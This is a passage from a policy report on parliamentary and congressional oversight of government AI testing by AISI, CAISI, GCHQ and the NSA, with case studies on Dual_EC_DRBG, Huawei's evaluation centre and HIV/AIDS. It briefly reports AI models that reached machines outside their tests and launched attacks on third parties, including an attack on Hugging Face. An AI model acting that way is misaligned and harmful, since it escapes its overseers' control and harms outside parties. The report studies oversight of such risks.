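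The Prime Minister also has some control over when the ISC's reports are published. The ISC sent Boris Johnson its report on Russian interference in October 2019. He did not clear it before that December's election, and it could not be published until a new committee was formed, which released it in July 2020.

### One test, two committees

Suppose AISI and GCHQ test an unreleased model together. AISI sets 40 hacking tasks. GCHQ adds ten, based on methods it has seen foreign spies use, and runs them on its classified computers. The model solves 22 of AISI's tasks and eight of GCHQ's. In one of the GCHQ runs, it connects to a machine outside the test. Ministers tell the developer they are worried, and the developer releases the model anyway.

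| What legislators want to know | Who could ask | What could stop them |
|---|---|---|
| What the test cost AISI | A select committee | Very little |
| The score on AISI's tasks | A select committee | A minister could cite national security or the developer's confidentiality |
| The score on GCHQ's tasks | The ISC | A minister could withhold it, or the Prime Minister could cut it from the report |
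| How the model reached an outside machine | The ISC | The same, along with the limits on operational matters |
| Why ministers did not stop the release | A select committee | Ministers could give a vague answer |

The model solved 55% of AISI's tasks and 80% of GCHQ's. Ten tasks are too few to prove much, but the gap suggests that the model is more dangerous against real networks than AISI's tests indicate. A select committee might see only the 55% score and conclude that the model is mediocre.

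The ISC could learn about the 80%, but it has no clear right to see AISI's half of the test. Outside the three intelligence agencies, it can examine only the security work covered by a memorandum agreed with the Prime Minister. The memorandum dates from 2013, ten years before AISI existed. Unless it has since been amended to cover AISI, the ISC would have to rely on whatever GCHQ kept from the joint test. GCHQ would probably have a copy of the full results, so this gap may matter less in practice.

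Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee (ISC) has complained about similar gaps before. When ministers set up the Investment Security Unit, which screens company takeovers for security risks, they put it in the business department and left its oversight to the business committee, although much of the unit's evidence is secret.

### AISI changes departments

Until July 2026, AISI belonged to DSIT, the science ministry, and the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee scrutinised it. Andy Burnham then became Prime Minister and abolished DSIT. AISI moved to the Cabinet Office, according to that department's fact sheet *Machinery of Government changes* (22 July 2026).

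Saskia Koopman (2026), in *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo*, reported that ministers had spread the rest widely. The business department took AI investment and infrastructure, while the culture department took cyber security. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, now works for both the Prime Minister's office and the business department. The arrangement is confusing enough that on 30 November the AISI web page for de Zoete and Burnikell's letter to Burnham still listed the institute as part of DSIT.

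The committees changed too. Research Agenda's *Science committee to go back to its old remit* (2026) reported that from 14 September the science committee would formally cover only the Government Office for Science, a small advisory body. A new Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee would cover the enlarged business department. Neither remit includes the Cabinet Office, which the Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee normally covers.

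Formally, then, oversight of AISI falls to a committee known mainly for its work on the civil service and the constitution, but in practice the business committee has taken it on. The business committee had already questioned Narayan in public on 8 July for an inquiry into *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026). It also has grounds to question him because he is partly a business minister. But its oversight of AISI itself depends on the government's willingness to cooperate.

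### What the committees did in 2026

Chi Onwurah, chair of the science committee, wrote to Narayan ten days before the committee was due to lose responsibility for the subject. In her letter, the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked what reporting rules applied to incidents such as the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face, and whether voluntary commitments from AI companies were still enough. She also raised a conflict of interest. Matt Clifford, who chairs the public research funder ARIA, had taken a lobbying role at Anthropic and intended to keep both jobs.

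Onwurah did not ask about AISI's own failed test, although journalists were already writing about it. She wanted a reply by 18 September, four days after her committee's remit was due to shrink.

Narayan told Parliament about AISI's incident on 7 September, along with the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. He used a written statement, which lets a minister inform MPs without facing their questions.

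On the same day, the business committee's chair, Liam Byrne, complained to AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, about the difficulty of arranging a meeting with the institute (*Business and Trade Committee meeting*, 2026). The committee had asked for one in July. AISI took almost two months to respond, then proposed a date when MPs would be away for the party conferences. Byrne said this was "not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament".

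The delay is weak evidence of secrecy, because AISI was changing departments that summer and dealing with the aftermath of attacks that models had launched on third parties from its systems. Still, a committee with an established right to examine the institute might not have waited so long.

Byrne also wrote to Narayan about regulation. In his reply of 23 September, Narayan (2026) agreed that advanced AI deserved "serious scrutiny" and said he was keeping every option under consideration. For details of the government's approach, he enclosed a copy of his own article in *The Times*.

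Byrne got his hearing on 13 October. The committee's schedule for *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026) began with four AI researchers, including Geoffrey Irving, AISI's former chief scientist. Representatives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta came next. De Zoete appeared last, with Cat Little, the Cabinet Office's permanent secretary, and an official from the business department. The committee's announcement, *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026), listed possible questions, including whether firms would accept mandatory reporting of deceptive behaviour by models and of signs that human control was failing.

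The order of the panels let the MPs put the former insiders' warnings to the companies within the hour. They also got at least one useful answer from the government. According to Byrne, in *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), senior officials admitted that the government had "still not decided how or when it will act".

### An institute without a law behind it

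AISI has no statute of its own. Ministers created it, renamed it and moved it between departments without needing a vote in Parliament. When Peter Kyle announced in Munich that the institute would not focus on bias, MPs had no bill to amend and could only question or criticize a decision he had already made.

The lack of a statute also leaves AISI without powers over companies. On 18 November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) praised AISI's "invaluable work" but listed ten gaps in British AI safety policy. Among them, no law entitles AISI to see a model, developers need not report incidents, and the government lacks the power to restrict or halt a model's deployment. The committee noted that voluntary cooperation guarantees nothing when a company and public testers disagree about whether a model is safe.

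In the imagined joint test, these gaps would leave ministers able to do little more than complain. They could not have insisted on testing the model. If a select committee asked why they had allowed its release, they could give only the true but unsatisfying answer that they had no power to stop it.

This weakness predates the security mandate. In 2024 the science committee found that the institute, which then still had "safety" in its name, could not get access to some developers' models before release. Rowe reported in *MPs on AI* that the committee called on the next government to name any developers that had refused. In September 2026 the White House asked for new models to be withheld from AISI, which showed that access could still be lost. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that only legislation can change that.

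The first gap the business committee identifies is that nobody has defined which harms and levels of risk are acceptable. Khlaaf and West make much the same complaint about military AI. The committee wants the government to make these decisions with advice from scientists, and to answer to Parliament for them.

Only one of the five approaches the MPs proposed, making it a crime to misuse models for harm, is aimed mainly at malicious users. The others include a legal duty on developers to prevent harm and a set of digital rights for the public. Seven of the committee's 11 members, including Byrne, belong to the governing Labour party, so the criticism came largely from the government's own side.

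### Has the security mandate weakened Parliament?

In 2026, MPs questioned AISI's leadership in public, and a committee published a long list of what the institute cannot do. This is good evidence against critics' concern that reframing AI testing as security work by itself puts it beyond parliamentary scrutiny. The main disruption to oversight that year came from the abolition of DSIT, which ministers justified on grounds of growth and better government.

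The record is limited evidence. MPs would have turned to AISI after the summer's incidents whatever it was called, so nobody can tell whether they would have learned more from an institute with a "safety" mandate. Most of the committee's findings concern companies and the law, so they do not show that MPs can examine the work AISI does with the intelligence agencies.

Written answers to MPs suggest that AISI's national security work is harder for Parliament to scrutinise. In October 2025, Narayan told an MP that AISI had tested more than 30 models (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). His March 2026 answer on AI and national security was much vaguer. He wrote that the institute "works with the national security community", but didn't name an agency or a joint project (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The business committee also relied on a public source in *Guardrails for growth*, citing a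 speech by the head of MI5 as evidence that hostile groups were interested in AI.

Moving AISI into GCHQ would change far more. If ministers had done so in 2025, the ISC would have become its main overseer, and July's failed test would have been discussed in a closed meeting. Officials from the National Cyber Security Centre sometimes give public evidence to select committees, so MPs would not have been shut out entirely. But de Zoete's successor at GCHQ would probably have had an easy reason to decline Byrne's invitation, and the public would have depended on what the Prime Minister let the ISC publish.

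### How Congress divides the work

American oversight is divided in a similar way. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, so its natural overseers are the House science committee and the Senate commerce committee, which mostly hold open hearings.

The NSA answers mainly to the House and Senate intelligence committees, which do most of their work in secret. As part of the Defense Department, it also answers to the armed services committees. Federal law requires the government to keep the intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities. These committees also draft the laws that authorize the agencies' spending, which gives the agencies a good reason to answer their questions.

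It is less clear whether testing a company's chatbot counts as an intelligence activity. The NSA could reasonably call it cyber defence, which would weaken its legal duty to volunteer information, though the committees could still ask for it. But the process that President Trump set up in June also involves Homeland Security, the Treasury and the White House, so several other committees have a claim to oversee parts of it, and none has a clear view of the whole.

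The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. At a civilian office such as CAISI, its auditors can read files, interview staff and publish what they find. If an agency refuses to hand over records, the GAO can usually sue, but not for records of activities that the president has designated as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. Under a 2011 directive from the director of national intelligence, intelligence agencies should generally cooperate with the GAO but may deny it access to their core intelligence work.

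The auditors therefore have a better claim to see AI testing if it counts as cyber defence, and the intelligence committees have a better claim if it counts as intelligence.

A lack of requests from Congress can limit oversight, as can the law. In 2008 the GAO's head, David Walker, told senators that his office still had space at the NSA but did not use it, because Congress was not asking for work there. The GAO mostly investigates what committees ask it to, so requesting a study of the June testing process would be an easy way to find out how much access it has in practice.

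### What Congress asked about CAISI's silence

Members of Congress began asking in August 2026 why CAISI had stopped publishing its reports, according to the Associated Press story carried by ABC News. Senator Ted Budd and Representative Ro Khanna both objected in writing. The White House does not appear to have given either a public explanation. When the Associated Press asked about the centre in November, the White House did not answer its specific questions, but pointed to Trump's new task force and to a report on AI risks that he had commissioned from his council of science advisers.

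Tucker (2026) reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that some legislators also attacked the administration's AI strategy as "ad-hoc" in early August. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representatives Greg Casar and Lori Trahan called for hearings on the Hugging Face attack, and 20 representatives asked the Speaker of the House to schedule open ones. Irwin (2026) reported in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* that, by 4 September, she could find no committee planning a hearing. One congressional aide told her that the requests had vanished "into the August recess void".

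Irwin mostly blames the calendar. The House had one working week left before the November elections, and members were busy with a budget bill and the Iran war. Party control also mattered, because Sanders, Casar and Trahan were all in the minority, which cannot schedule hearings or issue subpoenas. Byrne could call his hearing because he chairs a committee. The contrast between London and Washington that autumn is therefore poor evidence that moving tests into the NSA silenced Congress. Legislators who wanted to question Commerce Department officials in public could have done so.

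New laws could require officials to report without waiting for a hearing. Jay Obernolte's House bill would establish CAISI in law, which would give Congress a stronger basis for objecting when the White House tells the centre to stop publishing. A Senate bill that Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 goes further in some respects. It would set up an Energy Department programme to test advanced AI, covering loss of control as well as weapons, and would require the energy secretary to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within about a year.

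Neither bill has good prospects this year, because any bill Congress hasn't passed will lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027. Irwin thought the annual defence bill might include some AI measures related to national security. That route would favour reporting duties for the NSA over duties for a civilian centre, and the resulting reports could well go to committees that keep them secret.

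### Can cleared committees do better?

Defenders of relocation can reply that secret oversight is more thorough. A committee with clearance can ask for documents that ministers will not release, while Byrne's committee has to rely on AISI's account of them.

Past inquiries support the case for giving legislative committees access to classified records. Between 2009 and 2014, staff of the US Senate intelligence committee reviewed more than six million pages of CIA records on the agency's detention and interrogation of terrorism suspects. The committee's published summary, about 500 pages long, showed that the CIA had misled Congress and the White House about how brutal the programme was and how well it worked. In 2018 the UK Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee (ISC) reported 232 cases in which British personnel kept supplying questions or intelligence to allies after they knew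 or suspected that a detainee was being mistreated. A public committee could not have established that number from hearings.

But the Senate inquiry took more than five years, and AI companies replace their leading models within months. The inquiry also needed a large professional staff. The ISC has a small staff, and in 2025 it complained publicly that it had too few people and that the Cabinet Office controlled them. The ISC oversees parts of the Cabinet Office, which now also runs AISI, so an ISC inquiry into joint tests by AISI and GCHQ would depend on staff employed by a department whose work it was examining.

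A lack of expertise hampers oversight of AI more than oversight of interrogation. Any careful reader can recognize cruelty in a cable about an interrogation, but it takes a specialist to notice that testers scored a model too low because they gave it too little time. A public committee can ask a university laboratory to look for flaws in a test report, whereas a cleared committee can show the report only to people with the right clearance, many of whom work for the agencies or used to. The cleared committee could hire a few specialists, but it would have to compete for them with the AI companies, as the testers already do.

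Secrecy rules also limit what members may say about what they learn. Ron Wyden, a Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, knew that the NSA was collecting records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. He warned in 2011 that people would be stunned to learn how the government was interpreting its surveillance powers, but he could not tell them what he meant. At an open hearing in March 2013, he asked the director of national intelligence, James Clapper, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper said it did not, at least "not wittingly". The public learned of the bulk collection three months later, when Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked documents about it.

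American committees can get around this, unlike the ISC. Under House and Senate rules, an intelligence committee can vote to publish classified information, and if the president objects, the full chamber can decide. The House committee used its rule for the first time in 2018, to release a memo criticizing the FBI's surveillance of a former Trump campaign adviser. The memo was partisan and Trump was happy to see it published, so its release is weak evidence that a committee would defy a president over an AI test.

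Secret oversight can still change what an agency does. If members of an intelligence committee discovered that the NSA was using the "covered" label to punish a company for criticizing the president, they could confront the director and threaten the agency's budget, and the director might well back down. But the company and voters would probably never learn why the label had been removed.

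## What happened when security agencies took on civilian tasks before?

Security agencies have a mixed record on civilian problems. The NSA very probably planted a weakness in an American encryption standard, while GCHQ's cyber security arm oversaw unusually blunt public reports on equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei. HIV/AIDS is a looser comparison, because diplomats and health officials called the disease a security threat but no security agency took over the work.

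### A random number generator with a secret

Encryption depends on keys that nobody can guess, so computers make them from numbers that look random. Anyone who can predict those numbers can work out the keys and read the encrypted messages. In 2006 NIST, the standards institute that now houses CAISI, approved four methods of generating such numbers. One of them, Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the NSA, which also supplied its two constants, P and Q.

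P and Q are points on an elliptic curve, a kind of curve whose points can be multiplied by whole numbers. Multiplying is easy, but finding the multiplier from the result is practically impossible. The generator keeps a secret number, s. In each round it outputs a number based on s × Q, then uses s × P to make its next secret number.

Someone who chooses the constants can cheat by picking a private number, e, and setting P = e × Q. Multiplying the generator's latest output, s × Q, by e then gives s × P, which is the generator's next secret number. With that number, the cheat can work out everything the generator will produce afterwards.

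Ordinary numbers can illustrate the trick. If Q is 5 and e is 3, then P is 15. When s is 7, the generator outputs 35 and moves on to 105, which is 3 × 35. Anyone can find the 3 here by dividing 15 by 5, but on the curve only the person who chose it knows it.

The generator drops 16 of the 256 bits in each output, which leaves an attacker only 65,536 possibilities to try, very little work for a computer. In 2006 researchers found that the output was also slightly biased. Dropping more bits would have fixed the bias and, as people later realized, made the trapdoor impractical to use. The NSA said this was unnecessary, and NIST agreed.

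NIST had plenty of warning, according to an outside review, the NIST Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology's *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014). In 2004, NIST staff asked a company involved in the work where the constants came from and were told that the NSA had said not to discuss it. By 2005, NIST knew that a trapdoor was possible. It let companies generate their own constants, but a product still had to include the NSA's constants to get government certification.

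In 2007 two researchers publicly demonstrated how a trapdoor could work. In response to a magazine column on the subject, NIST said it had no evidence that anyone knew the secret number, and it kept the standard. NIST did not change its position until September 2013, after documents leaked by Edward Snowden revealed an NSA programme to insert weaknesses into commercial encryption. Within days NIST advised against using the generator, and in April 2014 it removed the generator from the draft of a revised standard.

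More than 50 certified cryptographic modules included the generator. The NSA had reportedly paid RSA Security $10 million to make the generator the default in a popular software library, though RSA denied knowingly adopting a flawed algorithm.

Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist and one of the reviewers, rejected the argument that a trapdoor only the NSA can open helps to catch terrorists and exposes nobody else. He pointed out that a software company, or a malicious employee, could gain the same power by putting its own constants into a product. In December 2015 the network equipment maker Juniper disclosed that it had found unauthorized code in its firewalls. Researchers worked out that an intruder had replaced the constant Q in the product with another, which would have let the intruder read customers' traffic.

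### What the 2014 review said about independence

NIST's advisory committee asked seven experts to investigate. Each wrote a separate report because federal law barred them from issuing a joint one. One of the experts, Felten, concluded that NIST "failed to exercise independent judgment" and deferred to the NSA. NIST had no specialist in elliptic curves on its staff when it approved the standard. Its employees told the reviewers that they had asked whether there was a trapdoor, when they should have asked whether to approve an algorithm that could have one.

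The experts disagreed about intent. Ron Rivest, an MIT cryptographer, considered a deliberate trapdoor almost certain, and Felten thought it highly likely. Steven Lipner of Microsoft saw no clear signs that either agency had tried to undermine the algorithm. Bart Preneel, a Belgian cryptographer, could not tell whether NIST had been complicit, partly because he had seen few of the original documents.

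The documents were slow to arrive because the NSA had to review its correspondence with NIST before NIST could release it. The NSA also sent nobody to the reviewers' main meeting. NIST later published large files of emails and notes, along with its memorandum of understanding with the NSA. In 2015 the NSA's director of research called the agency's continued support for the algorithm "regrettable" but did not admit to planting anything.

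The Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology told NIST to hire more cryptographers and to make sure it could reject the NSA's advice when necessary. NIST then had only a handful of cryptographers, and Rivest suggested a team of about 40. The committee also advised NIST to seek changes to the required consultation with the NSA wherever it hindered independent work. The digital rights group Access Now wanted to go further and welcomed efforts in Congress to separate the two agencies, including an amendment that would have barred spending on their consultations.

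Complete separation would have meant losing useful advice from the NSA. In the 1970s the agency changed the design of the earlier Data Encryption Standard in ways that protected it from an attack academics discovered only years later. But the NSA also pushed for a shorter key, which made the standard easier to break. NIST needed people who could tell the agency's good advice from its bad advice.

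Under the 2014 advice, NIST was supposed to decide and the NSA to advise. Executive Order 14409 nearly reverses these roles for AI, with the NSA deciding and NIST advising. In 2006 NIST gave away authority that it legally had, but it has no such authority over the classified AI tests.

The comparison with AI testing is weaker on motive. The NSA gains directly from a bad encryption standard, because it can read more messages, but it would gain little from a bad test of AI models. A conflict of interest would arise later, when a model finds a flaw that the agency's own hackers could use. The harm also differs, since a bad random number generator weakens every product that relies on it, while a bad test doesn't change the model.

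The AI case is worse in one respect, because outside researchers cannot inspect a classified benchmark. NIST had published the algorithm and the constants, so researchers could spot the possible trapdoor years before Snowden's leaks.

### Publishing Huawei's faults

Britain began using Huawei's equipment in its telephone and broadband networks in the 2000s. To manage the risk, the government and the company agreed to set up a centre in Banbury, Oxfordshire, to examine the products for security faults. The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in 2010. Huawei owned it, but its staff needed the same level of security clearance as members of the intelligence services.

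In 2013, Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee questioned whether a centre run by Huawei could police Huawei. The government created an oversight board the following year. The head of the National Cyber Security Centre, who also sat on GCHQ's board, chaired it. A Huawei executive was deputy chair, and the other members came from government and the telecoms industry. The board published an unclassified report every year from 2015.

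The board's 2019 report found "serious and systematic defects" in Huawei's software engineering. The law firm Skadden's *UK Government Issues Report on Huawei* (2019) called it the most detailed public expression of concern about Huawei's security by any government to date.

The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* found that the software for one Huawei mobile base station contained 70 full copies of OpenSSL, a common encryption library, in four different versions. A later release had only six copies, but it still seemed to contain code with ten publicly known flaws, some dating back to 2006. In places, programmers had redefined a "safe" command to run the unsafe one, which made the code look safer than it was.

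The board also admitted that the centre couldn't confirm that the source code its staff had read matched the software running on networks. Networks run a translated version of the code that computers can execute, and Huawei's methods for producing that version were too disorderly to verify. AI testers have a similar problem if a developer changes a model between the test and the release.

The NCSC blamed the defects on poor engineering rather than interference by the Chinese state. This is good evidence of its honesty, because in 2019 the United States was pressing its allies to drop Huawei and would have welcomed a hint of spying.

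### Why GCHQ's cyber arm could be so open

The board had a written duty to report each year to the National Security Adviser, who passed copies to the ISC. The adviser was then supposed to reassure ministers, Parliament and eventually the public about the risks. A missing report would have been conspicuous, but the public had no enforceable right to see one. Every page carries a notice that the information is exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, so the public could read the reports only as long as the government chose to publish them.

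The board's members said they published technical evidence partly to help British network operators without a seat on the board understand their own risks. In 2018, the centre reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to operators. The public report described these by type, such as memory-handling errors, without telling an attacker where to find them.

Huawei had a strong reason to cooperate, since it wanted to keep selling in Britain. Outsiders could not check the findings because they could not inspect Huawei's code. But the company had good reason to object to a false accusation, and its executive was among the members who unanimously approved the 2019 report. The members also agreed that the report needed no confidential annex.

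GCHQ could have exploited some faults in Huawei's equipment to spy abroad, because many foreign networks used the same equipment. Nobody outside the agency can be sure that it passed on everything it knew. But British homes and businesses relied on that equipment too, so leaving a fault unrepaired would have endangered them.

Even so, a contractual dispute in 2020 restricted which products the NCSC could choose to examine, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021). Ernst & Young audited the centre each year to check that Huawei's headquarters was not controlling it, and the board was satisfied overall. But the board complained that contracts should not restrict the NCSC in this way. AISI is more exposed to such pressure because it has no legal right to see a model.

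Openness did not make Huawei improve quickly. The HCSEC Oversight Board was satisfied in *Huawei cyber security evaluation centre* (2017) that the risks had been "sufficiently mitigated", but by 2019 it could give only limited assurance. Huawei promised to spend $2 billion on better engineering, but the centre saw no overall improvement in quality during 2020. In July of that year, ministers ordered operators to remove Huawei from 5G networks by the end of 2027, mainly because American sanctions had cut off its supply of trusted chips.

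This case is hard to apply to AI mainly because Huawei was foreign, so British ministers did not have to defend it as a national champion. The closest American equivalent is CAISI's work on Chinese AI models, which also produced detailed public criticism, while most of CAISI's results on American models stayed private. The Huawei reports show that a security agency can be candid about a foreign supplier, but they are much weaker evidence that the NSA would publish unflattering results about OpenAI or Google, whose products its own department wants to use.

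AI models also change faster than telecoms equipment. A base station may stay in service for a decade, so an annual report is useful for years, but a report on an AI model could be out of date before the committee finishes it.

### HIV/AIDS as a threat to security

In July 2000 the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1308, its first on a health issue. The Council warned that the HIV/AIDS pandemic, if unchecked, might endanger stability and security. Most of its practical requests concerned peacekeepers. For example, it asked countries to offer their troops education and voluntary testing. Governments, UN officials and scholars went on to argue more broadly that the epidemic could weaken armies, ruin economies and bring down states.

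Richard Feachem and Peter Piot, who led two of the main international AIDS organizations, described HIV as an extraordinary national security threat. Feldbaum, Lee and Patel (2006) explain in *The national security implications of HIV/AIDS* that the two men were trying to win stronger commitment from political leaders by appealing to their countries' interests. The people using security language were running health programmes, and they hoped to use it without handing those programmes over to security agencies.

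Stefan Elbe (2006), in *Should HIV/AIDS be securitized?*, used securitization theory to weigh the benefits and drawbacks of calling AIDS a security issue. He accepted that doing so could bring attention and resources. Funding for AIDS work in poorer countries did rise, from about $1.6 billion in 2001 to $8.3 billion in 2005, but drug prices also fell sharply in those years and activists campaigned hard for treatment. President George W. Bush presented the largest new programme, worth $15 billion over five years, chiefly as a work of mercy. The security argument probably helped bring AIDS to presidents' attention, but it is hard to say how much of the funding resulted from it.

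Elbe's first worry was about patients' rights. Security language shifts the response from community groups to armies and intelligence agencies, which can override the civil liberties of people with HIV. Describing the illness as an overwhelming threat also makes it harder to treat it as a normal medical condition, and gives people who fear being seen as a danger to the nation another reason to avoid testing.

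His other main worry was whom governments would help. If the aim is to keep a state stable, the people who keep it running come first. A health ministry with enough drugs for 1,000 of its 5,000 patients might normally begin with the sickest, but on security grounds it could begin with soldiers and senior officials. Similarly, a donor acting from national interest has little reason to help a badly affected country that has no strategic importance.

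Although Elbe criticized the security frame, he argued in a separate article for recognizing the epidemic's security dimensions. One reason was that soldiers were at high risk of infection and likely to spread it, so armed forces could do useful prevention work. In the 2006 article, he concluded that securitization theory could not settle the dilemma. He hoped that people who knew the dangers could make the link to security more carefully.

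His article is more useful as a warning than as a record of harm. Rushton, who studied how UN bodies discussed HIV/AIDS, doubted that Resolution 1308 had really securitized the disease and found that security had not become the dominant way of addressing it. Health agencies stayed in charge, which may explain why the worst dangers did not clearly materialize on a large scale. Governments could abuse patients' rights without the security label. Cuba, for example, began confining people with HIV to sanatoriums in 1986, before the resolution.

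One proposed remedy is to reserve the security label for emergencies. In *Infectious Diseases, Security and Ethics*, Selgelid and Enemark consider applying it only to fast-spreading germs, which would limit the occasions for suspending people's rights. But this would exclude HIV, which spreads slowly yet has killed tens of millions. A similar rule for AI would cover cyberattacks but not growing dependence on chatbots, however much damage that dependence eventually caused.

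The question of whom to help does arise in AI, in the choice of "trusted partners" under the American order. Starting with power companies and banks is reasonable if the danger is an attack on infrastructure, but it does little for someone whom a biased model steers away from a good career.

The comparison fails on secrecy, which hardly figured in the AIDS debate. Doctors published their results, and patients could see whether the drugs arrived. People with HIV organized and argued with governments about their treatment. People harmed by an AI system may not know a model was involved, and would find it harder to campaign over a test result they have never seen. The AIDS case is therefore more useful for judging how a security mandate affects priorities than how it affects accountability.

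### Publication, profit and expertise

| | Dual_EC_DRBG | Huawei centre | HIV/AIDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controlled publication | NIST published the standard; the NSA kept the constants' origin secret | A board led by GCHQ's cyber arm | Mostly health bodies and researchers |
| Could a security agency profit from the weakness? | Yes, by reading messages | Perhaps abroad, but Britain needed repairs | Not in the same way, though armies could gain priority for treatment |
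| Did civilians keep their own experts? | NIST had none on elliptic curves | Operators and Huawei had engineers; the government's experts were mostly in the NCSC | Yes |

The same three features help to explain all three cases, though three hand-picked cases cannot establish a rule. Control over publication matters most when the agency has something to hide. The NSA could withhold where its constants came from, while the Huawei board had to produce a report every year and included a member from the company it was criticizing.

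From 2007 anyone could read how the trapdoor might work, but the standard survived for another six years because NIST trusted the NSA's judgment over the critics'. Publication was not enough without an expert at NIST who could understand the criticism and had the standing to act on it.

An agency that both attacks and defends does not always choose attack, as GCHQ's defensive arm showed with Huawei. The choice seems to depend on who would be harmed if a flaw went unfixed. If AI models find flaws in software Americans use every day, the NSA would have some reason to get them fixed, because leaving them unfixed would expose its own country. That reason is weaker when the agency believes nobody else will find a way to exploit the flaw, as it may have believed about Dual_EC_DRBG.

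## Which arrangements could keep the expertise and reduce the costs?

NIST deferred to the NSA on encryption partly because it lacked its own experts. Having to report every year helped keep the Huawei oversight board candid. Most current proposals for AI testing would strengthen civilian expertise or require more publication. Fewer address which risks to test for, so a reform could make the American tests much more open and still leave out misalignment.

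### A public screen for a secret test

De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that governments should review powerful models before release and keep some technical details secret. De Mooy, an AI policy consultant, objects that outsiders cannot tell whether officials are following rules or doing as they please. She thinks a developer, a business customer or a member of Congress should be able to answer five questions:

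1. What makes a model covered?
2. How long can a review last, and what happens when time runs out?
3. Who decides which organizations get early access, and by what criteria?
4. What can a developer do if it thinks a decision is wrong?
5. What will the public learn, and when?

Her answer to the first question is modeled on export controls. For decades the US government published technical limits, such as the length of an encryption key, so that exporters could tell whether the rules applied to them, but it kept its assessment methods secret. For AI, officials could keep their benchmark classified and publish a rough screen based on a model's abilities or the computing power used to train it. A developer could then predict, before training ends, whether the government will want to review the model.

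Computing power is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger. President Biden's 2023 order set its threshold at 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU's. If a developer uses 8 × 10²⁵ calculations to train a general model and another 10²⁵ to train it on hacking exercises, the total of 9 × 10²⁵ is still under the American threshold, though the extra training may have raised the model's hacking ability from mediocre to excellent. De Mooy would therefore use any such threshold only as a first filter, alongside tests of dangerous abilities and checks for important changes after the main training.

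A public screen sacrifices little secrecy, and it would mostly help developers. It would not broaden the tests, and under the current order companies would only see more clearly that the government is interested in hacking.

On the second and fourth questions, De Mooy proposes a maximum review period, after which the developer may release the model unless officials invoke a specific legal power and explain why. She argues that the two-week restricted release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 showed that nobody had defined when the review period starts or what justifies extending it. Officials would have to choose one of five outcomes: release, release with conditions, limited deployment, a fixed delay to gather evidence, or restriction under a named law. The developer would get written reasons, with narrow redactions, and could appeal to another government authority.

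Release by default changes little while the scheme is voluntary, because developers can already release without waiting for the review. If Congress made the review compulsory, a fixed deadline would favour quick tests, such as scoring a model's hacking ability, over searches for misbehaviour that may appear in only one run out of 50.

### Summaries with required contents

De Mooy proposes that officials, at a minimum, publish yearly unclassified statistics on how many models they reviewed, how long the reviews took and what they decided. Officials would also send Congress an unclassified summary and announce promptly when a review led to a restriction. They could keep specific technical findings secret, but not the fact that a review had happened.

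Officials could meet such a duty with an unclassified summary that reveals almost nothing, such as "The agency assessed several models and took appropriate action." A law could prevent this by listing what each entry must contain, such as the length of the review, the outcome, and whether testers had looked at hacking, biological weapons, unprompted misbehaviour and effects on users. Recording which of these were not tested might be the most useful requirement, because it would expose a narrow focus without giving an attacker much help.

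Anonymity is difficult when few companies are involved. If four companies submit models in a year and officials report one restriction, journalists will probably work out whose model it was.

De Mooy would require notice to an inspector general or Congress if an agency failed to report. Repeated failures could end the programme unless legislators renewed it. The second penalty is less believable, since Congress would hesitate to let model testing lapse just because the NSA had missed a deadline.

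### An outside check on the NSA

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticizes Executive Order 14409 for letting the NSA's director both set the threshold and decide which models meet it. Nobody else with the right expertise is in a position to catch mistakes. The Federation proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research and development centers as assessors. The government funds these centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, and outside organizations run them.

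The centers already have staff with security clearances, secure buildings and contracts with the department, so the Federation considers the extra time and money manageable. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, as they do under FedRAMP, a programme in which outside assessors examine cloud computing services before agencies use them.

The centers' agreements restrict outside work, so they do not depend on AI companies for money, but they do depend on the government. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)*, each must have a long-term strategic relationship with the agency that supports it. The NSA sponsors one of the four candidates the Federation names, a computing center at the Institute for Defense Analyses. Such a center could well spot that testers had given a model too little time, but it would be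 a poor choice to investigate whether the NSA had delayed a model because its own hackers wanted it.

The Federation's other proposal is simpler and probably better. NIST, after consulting the directors of the NSA and CISA, would publish criteria for "trusted partners" based on what an organization does. A water company could then check whether it qualified, and critics could check whether officials had favoured an organization that did not. De Mooy estimates that roughly 100 organizations had early access in August 2026, none of them chosen under published criteria.

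Neither change would make the NSA test for misalignment. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) comes closer to addressing the wider problem. It proposes an independent body to accredit and fund AI evaluators, because developers now mostly test their own models or choose who tests them.

### A civilian lead with borrowed specialists

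A government could instead put a civilian body in charge and borrow specialists with security clearances for the work that requires secret information. AISI already works roughly this way, as did American civilian testers in 2024, when NSA experts helped them examine OpenAI's o1. Most of the work then remains subject to ordinary records laws and oversight by open committees. But a security agency may lend its people and still hold back its best methods.

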